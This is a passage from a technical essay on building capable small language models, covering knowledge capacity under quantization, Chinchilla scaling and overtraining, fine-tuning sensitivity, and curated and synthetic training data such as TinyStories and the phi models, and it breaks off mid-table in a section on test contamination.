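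Some questions require several searches, with later searches depending on the results of earlier ones. To find out whether the founders of two companies studied at the same university, the model has to identify both founders, look up where each one studied, and then compare the results. Retrieval supplies the facts, but the model needs a procedure for deciding what to look for next.

Retrieval therefore suits obscure facts better than common ones. Common facts help a model interpret a question, and they are the easiest to learn because ordinary text repeats them often. A sensible design would keep vocabulary and general background in the parameters and leave dates, prices and specifications to a database. How much background the model needs will vary with the task, so a firm would have to test it.

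Developers can also separate memory from computation inside the model. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), by researchers at Peking University and the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduces Engram, a large table in which the model looks up entries using the last few tokens of the text. For example, after "Alexander the", the model could fetch a stored list of numbers for that phrase and use it in later layers, instead of computing the phrase's meaning through attention and feed-forward calculations.

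The researchers varied how they split a fixed budget of parameters between experts and the table. The results followed a U-shaped curve, with a combination of the two working better than either extreme. They then built a 27-billion-parameter version, which outperformed a mixture-of-experts model with the same number of parameters and amount of computation. Their analysis suggests that the table frees the early layers from reconstructing fixed phrases, which leaves more of the network's depth for reasoning.

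The entries in Engram's table are parameters set by training, so the limit on bits per parameter applies to them too. The text alone determines which entries the model will need, so a program can fetch them from the computer's main memory before the calculation reaches them. The table therefore takes up no scarce memory on the graphics chip and adds very little delay. A model with such a table could have many parameters in total while using little computation and little fast memory.

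### One-bit weights

Quantization makes the limit on facts stricter, since a weight stored in one bit can't hold two bits of knowledge. The 16-bit weights in the biography experiments had many more bits than they needed. When Allen-Zhu and Li converted trained networks to 8-bit weights, the networks lost almost no capacity, but converting them to 4 bits cut their capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

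By those figures, a gigabyte of 8-bit weights holds 2 billion bits of knowledge, while a gigabyte of 4-bit weights holds only 1.4 billion, despite having twice as many parameters. For storing facts, 8-bit weights would be the better use of memory. But the result may depend on the method, because the networks were already full of knowledge and weren't trained further after the conversion.

The American company PrismML compresses models much further. Its *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) presents two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B. In the "ternary" version, every weight is −1, 0 or 1, which takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. In the 1-bit version, every weight is −1 or 1. Groups of weights also share a 16-bit scaling factor, which raises the averages to 1.71 and 1.125 bits per weight. The two versions take up 5.9 GB and 3.9 GB, compared with about 54 GB for the original.

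At 1.125 bits per weight, 27 billion weights can hold at most 30 billion bits of any kind. If the original stored 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, it held 54 billion, and the 1-bit version must have lost at least 44% of that. For the ternary version, the minimum loss is 14%. PrismML reports these average scores:

| Tests | Original | Ternary | 1-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 95.3 | 93.4 | 91.7 |
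| Programming | 88.7 | 86.0 | 81.9 |
| Knowledge and science | 83.1 | 77.0 | 73.4 |
| Use of software tools | 80.0 | 74.0 | 66.0 |
| Following instructions | 78.4 | 71.8 | 65.8 |
| Images | 72.6 | 65.2 | 59.6 |

Extreme compression evidently damages some skills as well as knowledge. The 1-bit version lost 9.7 points on knowledge and only 3.6 on mathematics, as one would expect if facts were harder to compress than skills. But it also lost 14 points on tool use and 12.6 on following instructions, neither of which depends much on obscure facts.

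The knowledge scores are also weak evidence about recall. They average two tests, MMLU-Redux and MuSR. MMLU-Redux consists of multiple-choice exam questions, so a model can often recognise the right answer without being able to produce it. MuSR tests reasoning about short stories that contain the necessary facts.

A newer ternary model, based on Qwen3.8 27B, comes closer to its original on several tests of software work. PrismML's *Introducing Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B*, from November 2026, reports that the model fixed 75.6% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 80.6% for the original. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, the ternary model scored 60.1 and the original 70.8. All seven tests in the announcement involve programming or tool use.

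Neither announcement includes a test of obscure facts, which the capacity limit should affect most clearly. Li's questions would suit such a test, because the original and compressed versions have the same number of parameters and learned from largely the same data. If the 1-bit version recalled everything the original did, the original must have stored those facts in no more than 1.125 bits per parameter.

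## Training a small model on more text

Part of the rise in capability density comes from training small models on much more text. A small model can reach the same loss as a larger one if it trains for longer, so a developer can pay more for training once and less for every answer afterwards. Scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and training data, show how much extra text this takes.

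### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted a formula to their losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

As before, N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. More text shrinks only the last term.

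Most large models of the time were trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size. Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, was trained on about one token per parameter. This followed the advice of Kaplan and colleagues, who recommended that developers with ten times as much computation train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. But Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning-rate schedule for all their models. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and developers usually lower it towards the end of a run. A schedule that is too long for the run gives a worse loss, so short runs looked less useful than they were.

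Hoffmann and colleagues matched the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run and found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same amount of computation as had been used for Gopher. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, and its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the standard rule of thumb.

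The constants they published for the formula didn't support this ratio. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from a chart in the original paper and found that its constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the constants had made the fit worse. A corrected fit gives:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

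With these constants, the best ratio is again about 20. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) repeated the fit in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* with three counts of the models' parameters that differed by up to 15%, and the best ratio stayed near 20.

The ratio comes from balancing the last two terms. Training takes about 6ND operations, so with a fixed budget, 1% more parameters means 1% fewer tokens. Adding the parameters lowers the size term by α percent, and losing the tokens raises the data term by β percent. The loss is lowest where these effects cancel out, which is where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. For 7 billion parameters and 140 billion tokens, the two sides are 0.063 and 0.064, so 20 tokens per parameter is almost exactly optimal.

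*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is optimal only for a fixed training budget. It doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards.

### Replacing a 7-billion-parameter model

Suppose a developer wants a model with 3 billion parameters to match one with 7 billion trained on 140 billion tokens. The larger model's size term is 0.182, its data term is 0.175, and its total loss is 2.173. The smaller model's size term is 0.244. To reach the same loss, its data term has to fall to 0.112, which takes 467 billion tokens, or 156 per parameter.

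Training the smaller model takes 8.4 × 10²¹ operations, 43% more than the 5.9 × 10²¹ for the larger one. It then generates each token with 6 billion operations instead of 14 billion, or 57% fewer. At 8 billion operations saved per token, the savings equal the extra training after about 316 billion generated tokens.

The table repeats the calculation for other sizes. Every model in it has the same predicted loss.

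| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training computation | Generated tokens to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 20 | 1 | – |
| 5 billion | 204 billion | 41 | 1.04 | 62 billion |
| 3 billion | 467 billion | 156 | 1.43 | 316 billion |
| 2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 690 | 2.8 | 1.1 trillion |
| 1.5 billion | 5.4 trillion | 3,600 | 8.3 | 3.9 trillion |

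Training a 5-billion-parameter model to match a 7-billion-parameter one takes almost no extra compute, but the extra compute rises steeply for smaller models. At about 1 billion parameters, the formula's size term alone is as large as the 7-billion model's size and text terms combined. Below that size, the formula predicts that no amount of text would let the smaller model match the larger one.

These figures depend on the constants, some of which are very uncertain. The estimate for B, for example, is 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293. With the original constants from Hoffmann and colleagues, the 3-billion-parameter model would need only 344 billion tokens and 5% more computation. The steep rise near a minimum size follows from the form of the equation, so it is more certain than the figures in any single row.

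### Adding the cost of use

In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) build the cost of using a model into the choice of its size. They look for the N and D that reach a target loss with the least total computation:

total = 6·N·D + 2·N·D_use

D_use is the number of tokens the model will process over its lifetime, counting both prompts and answers. The developer has to estimate it before training. The best N and D have no general algebraic solution, so the developer finds them numerically.

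If a model will process far fewer tokens in use than in training, the usual ratio of training text to parameters is close to optimal. For heavier use, the optimal model is smaller and trained on more text. For a developer who wants the quality of a standard 30-billion-parameter model and expects 10 trillion tokens of use, the optimal model has 13.6 billion parameters and is trained on 2.84 times as much text, which cuts total computation by 28%. The calculation uses the original Chinchilla constants, so the exact sizes are less reliable than the general finding that heavier use favors a smaller model.

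The case for smaller models can be stronger when measured in money, because chips are much less efficient at generating text than at training. Sardana and colleagues assume that a chip reaches 50% of its peak speed in training but only 1% when it generates an answer token by token. If the same chip did both jobs at those rates, the 3-billion-parameter model above would pay for itself after about 6 billion generated tokens instead of 316 billion. A busy service that answers many users at once uses its chips more efficiently, so its break-even point would fall between those two figures.

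They also tested whether small models keep learning for as long as the formula predicts. They trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, without repeating any text. Loss kept falling, and average scores on a broad set of tests kept rising, with no sign of a plateau. However, only the smallest model was trained on more than 1,000 tokens per parameter.

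An earlier proposal held that a model below about 30% of the standard size can never match a standard-size model, however much text it is trained on. Sardana and colleagues found no evidence for this limit, because loss kept falling as they trained on more text. But loss can keep falling while it approaches a floor. The corrected formula, for example, predicts that loss keeps falling, yet it still has a minimum model size, about 14% of the standard size in the example above.

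The gains from extra text were smaller than standard fits suggest. When Sardana and colleagues fitted the formula only to runs of up to 100 tokens per parameter, it overestimated the benefit of much longer training. Adding the longer runs made the predicted curves flatter. For the 3-billion-parameter model in the example, the formula gives about 290 billion tokens with their constants from the short runs and roughly 700 billion with those from all the runs.

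None of the fits matched the 150-million-parameter model's longest runs, so the formula may be too simple. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula. On one large collection of training runs, it was mostly more accurate than Chinchilla's at predicting losses outside the fitted range.

### How much text small models get

The table gives published token counts for several small models released since 2024, with Gopher and Chinchilla for comparison.

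| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9 billion | 8 trillion | 890 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | 3 trillion | 3,000 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 1 billion | 4 trillion | 4,000 |
| SmolLM-135M | 135 million | 600 billion | 4,400 |
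| SmolLM2-135M | 135 million | 2 trillion | 14,800 |

The two SmolLM models show diminishing returns from more training text. Yin Li (2026), in *L20-Edu-135M*, trained a model of the same size on 13 billion tokens and compared all three on six tests. Li's model averaged 41.5%, SmolLM 47.7% and SmolLM2 49.2%. SmolLM trained on 46 times as much text as Li's model and scored 6.2 points higher, while SmolLM2 trained on 3.3 times as much as SmolLM and scored 1.5 points higher. The models also learned from different data, so text quantity may not explain all of the gains.

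By the corrected formula, a model with 135 million parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens has a size term of 0.72 and a data term of 0.07. Almost all of its avoidable loss comes from its small size, and more text can't remove that part. OLMo-1B, which has about seven times as many parameters and was trained on 3 trillion tokens, averaged 56.8% on the same tests.

### Whether over-trained models are harder to fine-tune

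A small specialist usually needs fine-tuning, and long pretraining may make that less effective. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took OLMo-1B at different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each version to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the versions trained on more text were always better. Afterwards, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower at following instructions than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. It also did worse on general tests, scoring about the same as a version trained on 1.5 trillion.

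To find out why, they trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters and added random noise to the finished weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. Early in training, a model improves faster than its sensitivity to noise grows, so more text helps. Later the improvement slows while the sensitivity keeps growing, and eventually more text makes the model with noise added worse. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. A lower rate did less damage, but sometimes left the model worse at the new task.

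The damage matters less if it affects only abilities that a specialized model doesn't use. When Springer and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-1B to work with images, its score on that task kept rising with more pretraining, while some of its other abilities declined. But the instruction-following result shows that performance on the fine-tuning task can decline too.

A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no such decline at up to 3 trillion tokens. That is only about 430 tokens per parameter, whereas the 1-billion-parameter model began to decline at about 2,500, so the larger model may not have trained long enough to show a decline.

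Later work attributes much of the problem to how developers lower the learning rate. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, studied SmolLM3-3B, whose learning rate stayed constant for most of its training. Fine-tuning caused much more forgetting when it started from a version of the model saved after the rate began to fall. They argue that a falling rate moves a model into a "sharper" region, where small changes to the parameters raise the loss more. They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational and comes mostly from models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The falling rate may also not be the whole explanation, because the small models that Springer and colleagues trained all ended with a learning rate of zero, and the longer-trained ones were still more sensitive.

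If the falling learning rate is the problem, keeping it constant should help. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens at a constant rate. Compared with the best model trained at a falling rate, it averaged 1.5 points lower before fine-tuning and 0.7 points higher afterward. The experiment shows that an over-trained model can be easier to fine-tune, but it doesn't compare different amounts of text.

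Another remedy is to train a model to tolerate changes to its parameters. Sharpness-aware minimization does this by calculating each training step from a slightly worsened copy of the model. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), Watts, Li and colleagues, including some of the researchers behind the original finding, used it to train a 60-million-parameter model on 192 billion tokens. Fine-tuning on code then raised the model's loss on general text by 0.1 instead of 0.5.

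The method roughly doubles the computation needed for training, but it also works when used only at the end. Watts and colleagues applied it to OLMo-2-1B for 50 billion tokens, after 4 trillion tokens of ordinary training. The model forgot 31% less when they fine-tuned it on mathematics, and lost 40% less performance when they reduced its weights to 4 bits each. The second result is useful for models meant for phones.

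Developers who can't change the pretraining can still adjust the fine-tuning. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that over-training harmed OLMo-1B less when fine-tuning began gradually, or when the fine-tuning data included some of the original training text. Together, these results suggest that the problem is real but depends heavily on the training recipe, so it makes sense to adjust the recipe before giving up the extra text.

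### Why equal loss doesn't mean equal ability

Replacing model size with more training text assumes that two models with the same loss are equally good, which is roughly true of broad averages. Sardana and colleagues found that loss closely tracked the average score across all their tests, but tracked scores within each category less closely, partly because small models did little better than guessing on many tests. Bian, Yan and Venkataraman (2025), in *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models*, found that models with similar losses could differ in accuracy on individual tests of common sense and reading.

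A model's average score can also hide very poor performance on one task. The average score of Yin Li's model was 87% of SmolLM's, but after instruction training the model solved only 24 of the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K.

The two models in the worked example have equal losses, but each would probably do better than the other on some tasks. At 2 bits per parameter, the 7-billion-parameter model can store 14 billion bits of facts and the 3-billion-parameter model 6 billion. The smaller model was trained on over three times as much text, so it may have learned common patterns better, but it is likely to run out of room for obscure facts first.

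Fine-tuning can widen the difference between the two models. *EvoLM* (2025) cites earlier research in which the gains from fine-tuning depended more on a model's size than on how much text it had seen in pretraining. If that holds here, the 7-billion-parameter model would improve more on a given task than the smaller one, even though both had the same loss before fine-tuning.

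## Curated and synthetic training data

Training a small model on more text can't remove the part of its loss that comes from its size, but choosing different text can help, because the number of parameters a model needs depends on what the text requires it to learn. A model trained on the open web uses some of its parameters to learn advertising, sports results and half-finished code. Since 2023, developers of small models have tried to reduce that waste by filtering web text and by having larger models write new training text, known as synthetic data.

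### A child's vocabulary

In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) asked whether small models write badly because English is hard or because their training text covers too much. At the time, models with about 125 million parameters rarely stayed coherent for more than a few words. A model trained on Wikipedia has to learn facts about thousands of subjects as well as grammar, and Eldan and Li suspected that this overwhelmed small models.

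Eldan and Li had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words that a three- or four-year-old would understand. The main difficulty was that the stories were very repetitive, even at settings that make the output more random. They therefore collected about 1,500 basic words and required each story to include a randomly chosen verb, noun and adjective, such as "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient". If the words were split evenly among the three kinds, this would allow 125 million combinations. Each request also asked for randomly chosen features, such as a dialogue or a bad ending.

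Models with fewer than 10 million parameters learned to write several fluent paragraphs with almost perfect grammar. In one test, models continued a story in which Jane tastes Tom's soup and makes a face. A model with 28 million parameters wrote that the soup was too bitter and that Tom found her some bread and cheese instead. GPT-2 XL, an older general model with 1.5 billion parameters, wrote that Tom told Jane soup has to be "fresh like your daughter".

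Some abilities took more parameters than others. Models with 2.5 million and 33 million parameters both completed a prompt about a tired girl by sending her to bed. In another prompt, Lily likes cats and dogs, and her mother won't let her have a dog, "so instead she asked". The smaller model's completion had Lily ask for a dog again, while the larger model's had her ask her father for a cat.

A smaller vocabulary saves parameters. Eldan and Li kept only the 10,000 most common tokens, so at a width of 256 the word table takes 2.6 million parameters. A table for 50,000 tokens would take 12.8 million, more than the whole model. Simple stories also contain few facts to store and often repeat the same words and sentence patterns, which gives the model more practice at each.

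The comparison with GPT-2 XL favours the small models because it uses the kind of story they were trained on. GPT-2 XL can write about many subjects that are absent from the TinyStories training data. But the experiment shows that a model can write grammatically and keep a plot consistent with far fewer parameters than results from earlier small models suggested.

### Filtered code, textbooks and exercises

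Gunasekar and colleagues, including Eldan and Li, applied the same idea to Python with phi-1. They looked through samples of public code and found much of it poor material for learning to program. Many files depended on other files or contained only settings, and the interesting steps were often buried in long, badly documented functions.

The researchers started with about 35 billion tokens of code from public collections and the question site StackOverflow. GPT-4 rated about 100,000 samples for their educational value to a beginner. An existing code model converted each sample into a list of numbers, and they trained a classifier to predict GPT-4's rating from that list. The classifier could rate the remaining 35 million samples with little computation. They kept about 6 billion tokens, or 17% of the original.

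GPT-3.5 wrote the rest of the training data. Its Python textbooks totalled just under a billion tokens and mixed explanations with short programs. The researchers varied the topic and the intended reader to avoid repetition. GPT-3.5 also wrote about 880,000 exercises, totalling less than 180 million tokens. Each exercise gives a function's name and a description of what it should do, followed by the code. The researchers specified different function names to keep the exercises varied.

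The table shows the percentage of HumanEval problems solved after training on each kind of data.

| Training data | 350 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered code | 12.2 | – |
| Filtered code | 17.7 | – |
| Filtered code and textbooks | 20.1 | 29 |
| The same, then exercises | 45 | 50.6 |

The model trained on unfiltered code had stopped improving by the end of its 96,000 training steps, and the one trained on filtered code did better after 36,000. The exercises had a much larger effect than either the filter or the textbooks. The 350-million-parameter model trained on the exercises scored 16 points higher than the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained without them.

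Fine-tuning on the exercises also seemed to improve skills that the exercises didn't cover. Phi-1 became better at using Pygame and Tkinter, code libraries for games and graphical interfaces, though none of the exercises used them. Gunasekar and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning helped the model reorganise what it had learned earlier, but their evidence is a few worked examples.

The narrow data also limited phi-1, which writes only Python, knows little about less common libraries, and does substantially worse when a request contains grammatical mistakes.

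### Phi-1.5 with and without the web

In *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) extended the method to common sense and general knowledge. Their model, phi-1.5, has the same design as phi-1. They trained it on phi-1's data plus about 20 billion tokens of new textbook-like text. They generated this text from 20,000 chosen topics and included samples of web pages in the prompts for variety.

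They also trained a web-only version on filtered web pages and code, and a mixed version on both kinds of data. The table compares these three 1.3-billion-parameter models with Meta's Llama 2 7B.

| Test | Web only | Phi-1.5 | Mixed | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 60.4 | 73.4 | 74.0 | 69.1 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 32.9 | 44.4 | 44.9 | 43.4 |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 47.8 | 47.6 | 48.4 | 57.1 |
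| MMLU (exam questions) | 30.9 | 37.6 | 37.9 | 45.3 |
| HumanEval (Python) | 17.2 | 34.1 | 41.4 | 12.8 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | under 3 | 40.2 | 44.6 | 14.6 |

Synthetic text made a large difference on common sense, science, code and arithmetic, but almost none on HellaSwag. Llama 2 was well ahead on HellaSwag and MMLU. Li and colleagues note that HellaSwag arguably depends more on memorised knowledge, which would explain why the larger model did better on it. The GSM8K scores somewhat overstate the phi models' ability, because the models solved the problems by writing code.

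The mixed version did best on code and arithmetic, but it was trained on 300 billion tokens, compared with 150 billion for phi-1.5, so the web text may not explain all of the gain. The web-only version shows the effect of filtering more clearly. It used about 15% of RefinedWeb, a large web dataset, plus some code, and in most tests it still beat a model of the same size trained on all of RefinedWeb.

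### Phi-4 and its teacher

By December 2024, Microsoft had scaled up the approach to 14 billion parameters and about 10 trillion training tokens. In *Phi-4 Technical Report*, Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) argue that models learn more easily from synthetic text than from human writing. Someone writing up a mathematics problem may work out the answer elsewhere and put it first, so a model trained on that text has to predict the answer before seeing any of the steps. A language model generates each token from the ones before it, which makes its reasoning easier for another model to follow.

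Phi-4's synthetic data came from 50 procedures, most of which started with a human-written passage or question. To choose questions of suitable difficulty, the researchers had a model answer each one several times. They discarded questions as too easy if all the answers agreed, and as too hard or ambiguous if the answers were entirely inconsistent. For the remaining questions, they treated the most common answer as correct. In another procedure, a model read existing code and wrote the request that the code would satisfy. The researchers checked generated programs by running them, and had models criticise and revise their own text.

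These checks may help explain how phi-4 surpassed GPT-4o, the model that Abdin and colleagues call its teacher, on some tests. Suppose a teacher answers a question correctly 60% of the time. If its answers are independent, the majority of five answers will be correct 68% of the time, so the student learns from better answers than the teacher usually gives. Phi-4 also had further training after pretraining, including on pairs of better and worse answers. Here are some of its scores, with those of a Qwen model of about the same size:

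| Test | Phi-4 | Qwen2.5 14B Instruct | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 56.1 | 42.9 | 50.6 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 80.4 | 75.6 | 74.6 |
| HumanEval (Python) | 82.6 | 72.1 | 90.6 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 84.8 | 79.9 | 88.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 63.0 | 78.7 | 84.8 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 3.0 | 5.4 | 39.4 |

The SimpleQA score understates phi-4's factual knowledge. Abdin and colleagues trained the model to decline questions it couldn't answer, which lowered its score. Before that training, it scored higher than Qwen. They still describe its factual knowledge as fundamentally limited by its size. For example, it sometimes invents a biography when asked about a plausible but made-up name.

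The choice of data also affected factual knowledge. Abdin and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on synthetic text alone, repeating each source more than 20 times. It scored 12.1 points higher on HumanEval and 4.9 higher on MATH than phi-3-medium, the previous phi model of about that size, but 14.8 lower on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. When half of the training tokens came from rewritten web pages, the TriviaQA deficit was 7.7 points.

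They therefore put web text back into phi-4's training data. Its pretraining mix was 40% synthetic text, 15% rewritten web pages, 15% filtered web pages, 20% code, and 10% books, academic papers and similar sources. Training used each synthetic token about 14 times on average and each filtered web token only 1.2 times. A model needs many exposures to a fact to store it reliably, so phi-4 had little chance of learning facts that appeared on only a few web pages.

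The phi-4 work also qualifies the title of the phi-1 paper, *Textbooks Are All You Need*. The model needed web text for facts, and Abdin and colleagues found that questions written by people were substantially more effective for training than synthetic ones.

Later phi models rely more on reasoning examples from a stronger model. Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on web data and on selected demonstrations from OpenAI's o3-mini, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). *Microsoft Ships Aion Instruct, a 2.3B Open Model* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Microsoft replaced Phi-4-mini with the 2.3-billion-parameter Aion Instruct as the built-in model in its Edge browser. Microsoft describes the new model as smaller and faster, with comparable quality on everyday web tasks.

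### How large the generator must be

The first phi models left it unclear how good the model that writes the training text has to be. Gunasekar and colleagues expected significant gains from replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, because they noticed many errors in GPT-3.5's text.

In *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data* (2024), Chen, Waheed and colleagues had several models write textbook-style passages on topics taken from Wikipedia, then trained models with 350 million and 1.4 billion parameters on these passages. Text from GPT-4o worked better than text from GPT-3.5, and text from Llama 3.1 8B worked better than text from Mistral 7B.

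Rewriting existing web pages seems to need a much less capable generator. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, had Llama 3 models of three sizes rewrite the same pages. The 8-billion-parameter model produced better training text than the 3-billion one, but the 70-billion model was no better than the 8-billion one, and was consistently worse at rewriting pages in clear, encyclopedia-like English.

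*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, April 2026) put the threshold lower still. The researchers used Google's Gemma 3 models to turn web pages into mathematical word problems with solutions, and mixed these in equal parts with good web text. They then trained new models of four sizes on 21 billion tokens. The table shows the new models' average scores on 12 tests.

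| Size of the trained model | 270M generator | 1B generator | 4B generator | 12B generator | 27B generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.0 | 12.1 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 1.2 billion | 13.8 | 15.3 | 15.1 | 14.7 | 14.8 |
| 2.9 billion | 13.8 | 16.0 | 14.8 | 16.4 | 15.7 |
| 6.2 billion | 14.4 | 16.9 | 16.7 | 17.1 | 16.7 |

Increasing the generator from 270 million to 1 billion parameters helped at every size. Beyond that, the differences followed no clear pattern, and many were about as large as the variation from changing the random seed (up to 0.5 points either way). However, one complicated prompt, which asked the generator to plan before rewriting, worked better with a 4-billion-parameter generator.

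These results may be compatible with those of Chen and colleagues. A model writing from a topic name has to supply the facts itself, rather than take them from a page it is rewriting. Chen and colleagues also compared different families and generations of models, so their better results may come from improvements other than size.

A small model can generate synthetic data with much less compute than a large one. Niklaus and colleagues used the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 to write a dataset of 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 chip hours. An earlier project, REWIRE, used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and took about 352,000 chip hours to write 400 billion tokens.

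### Prompts, variety and whole books

The instructions given to the generator mattered more than its size. In tests by Niklaus and colleagues, the best collection of ordinary web text scored 13.8. Rewriting pages as word problems raised the score to 15.3, as tables with a question to 14.8, as FAQs to 14.5, and as tutorials to 14.3. Rewriting them in Wikipedia's style gave only 13.1, so cleaner prose alone didn't help.

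Some of the gain may come from practising the format of the tests. Many tests consist of questions and answers, as do most of the successful rewrites. The table format added 18.7 points on SQuAD, which asks questions about a passage, while scores on HellaSwag fell. Niklaus and colleagues warn that matching the test format more closely is not the same as improving the data. Still, such practice may be useful for a small specialist model if its real work has the same format.

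In their study, SmolLM2 generated the text that produced the highest-scoring models, even though it followed instructions less closely than Alibaba's Qwen3 1.7B. When asked for word problems, Qwen always supplied both a problem and a solution, while SmolLM2 gave a complete solution only 68% of the time. But of 10,000 texts by Qwen, 7,619 began with "Problem:", whereas SmolLM2 used 1,897 different openings. The researchers call this repetition "template collapse" and think it leaves less for a model to learn. SmolLM2's own training also included rewriting, which may account for part of its advantage.

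Chen and colleagues tried to measure the variety of a dataset. They had a language model sort ten random passages into groups by subject and style, then divided the number of groups by the average number of passages in each. Five groups of two passages give a score of 2.5, while two groups of five give 0.4. They repeated this thousands of times for each dataset and averaged the scores. Datasets with higher scores tended to produce better models, especially after fine-tuning. Asking for different styles and audiences increased variety, but asking for too many passages on one topic made the text redundant.

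The order of the text matters too. In *Beyond Rephrasing*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) generated 686,000 textbooks. They collected passages on more than 15,000 subjects, grouped them by theme, planned a table of contents for each book and wrote each section from the passages. They then used the textbooks in a late stage of training a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. Books made up 8% of the training text.

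Training on each textbook as a single document raised the model's average score on 28 tests by 1.02 points over training on the same text with each section as a separate document. Joining sections from different books into documents of the same length gave no improvement over separate sections, so length alone wasn't the cause. Training on full textbooks also gave an average 1.17 points higher than training on separately rewritten pages and 1.09 points higher than training on ordinary books. These gains are small, and each version had only one training run. But in a second experiment, with Llama 3 8B, full textbooks also gave better results than both ordinary books and randomly joined sections.

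### The best share of synthetic text

Kang and colleagues trained over 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on different mixtures of synthetic and web text. Training on rewritten web pages alone was no faster than training on the original kind, and training on generated textbooks alone was clearly worse. But a mixture of one third rewritten pages and two thirds ordinary web pages reached the same loss as ordinary pages alone with 5 to 10 times less training, at least for large amounts of data.

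The estimated best share of rewritten text in the training data is about 30%. The estimate is rough because the detailed search tested 20% and 50% but nothing in between. For generated textbooks, the best share was often below 5% for small models and small amounts of data. Synthetic text also became less useful as models grew, which would make it better suited to small models.

Niklaus and colleagues found that a much higher share of synthetic text worked best, 60% to 80%, though every share from 10% to 90% beat web text alone in their experiments. Phi-4's mix falls between the two estimates, with 55% synthetic or rewritten text, not counting synthetic code.

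The two studies used different measures, prompts and web data. Kang and colleagues measured loss on ordinary English text, leaving out code and mathematics, which gave an advantage to models trained mostly on ordinary text. Niklaus and colleagues used scores on question-answering and other tests, which favour models trained on questions and solutions. A developer would therefore have to find the best share of synthetic text for the intended task, and someone building a mathematics tutor could reasonably use more than someone building a general writing assistant.

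The choice of measure also affects how far Kang and colleagues' results contradict the early phi papers. They found that synthetic textbooks alone do worse than web text, whereas phi-1.5 beat its web-only version. But phi-1.5's largest gains were in code and arithmetic, which Kang and colleagues didn't test. The synthetic text also came from different models. GPT-3.5 wrote at least some of phi-1.5's, while a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model wrote Kang and colleagues'. The studies agree that mixing synthetic and web text is usually better than using synthetic text alone. Niklaus and colleagues found this for all four of their formats, though the difference for word problems was only 0.1 points.

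### Contamination

Synthetic exercises could raise test scores simply by resembling the test. Contamination, meaning test questions or close copies in the training data, is a particular concern for phi-1 because its exercises have the same format as HumanEval and raised its score so much.

Gunasekar and colleagues first looked for copied wording. Only four HumanEval problems shared 13 consecutive words with any exercise, and all four were false alarms. This method misses exercises that ask for the same program in different words, so they also compared the meaning and structure of the code. They then removed the exercises that resembled HumanEval problems and retrained the model.

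The table shows the results of removing the 42,500 closest matches, with scores as percentages. StarCoder is a code model with 15.5 billion parameters, about twelve times as many as phi-1.

| HumanEval problems | Number | Phi-1 | Phi-1 retrained | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
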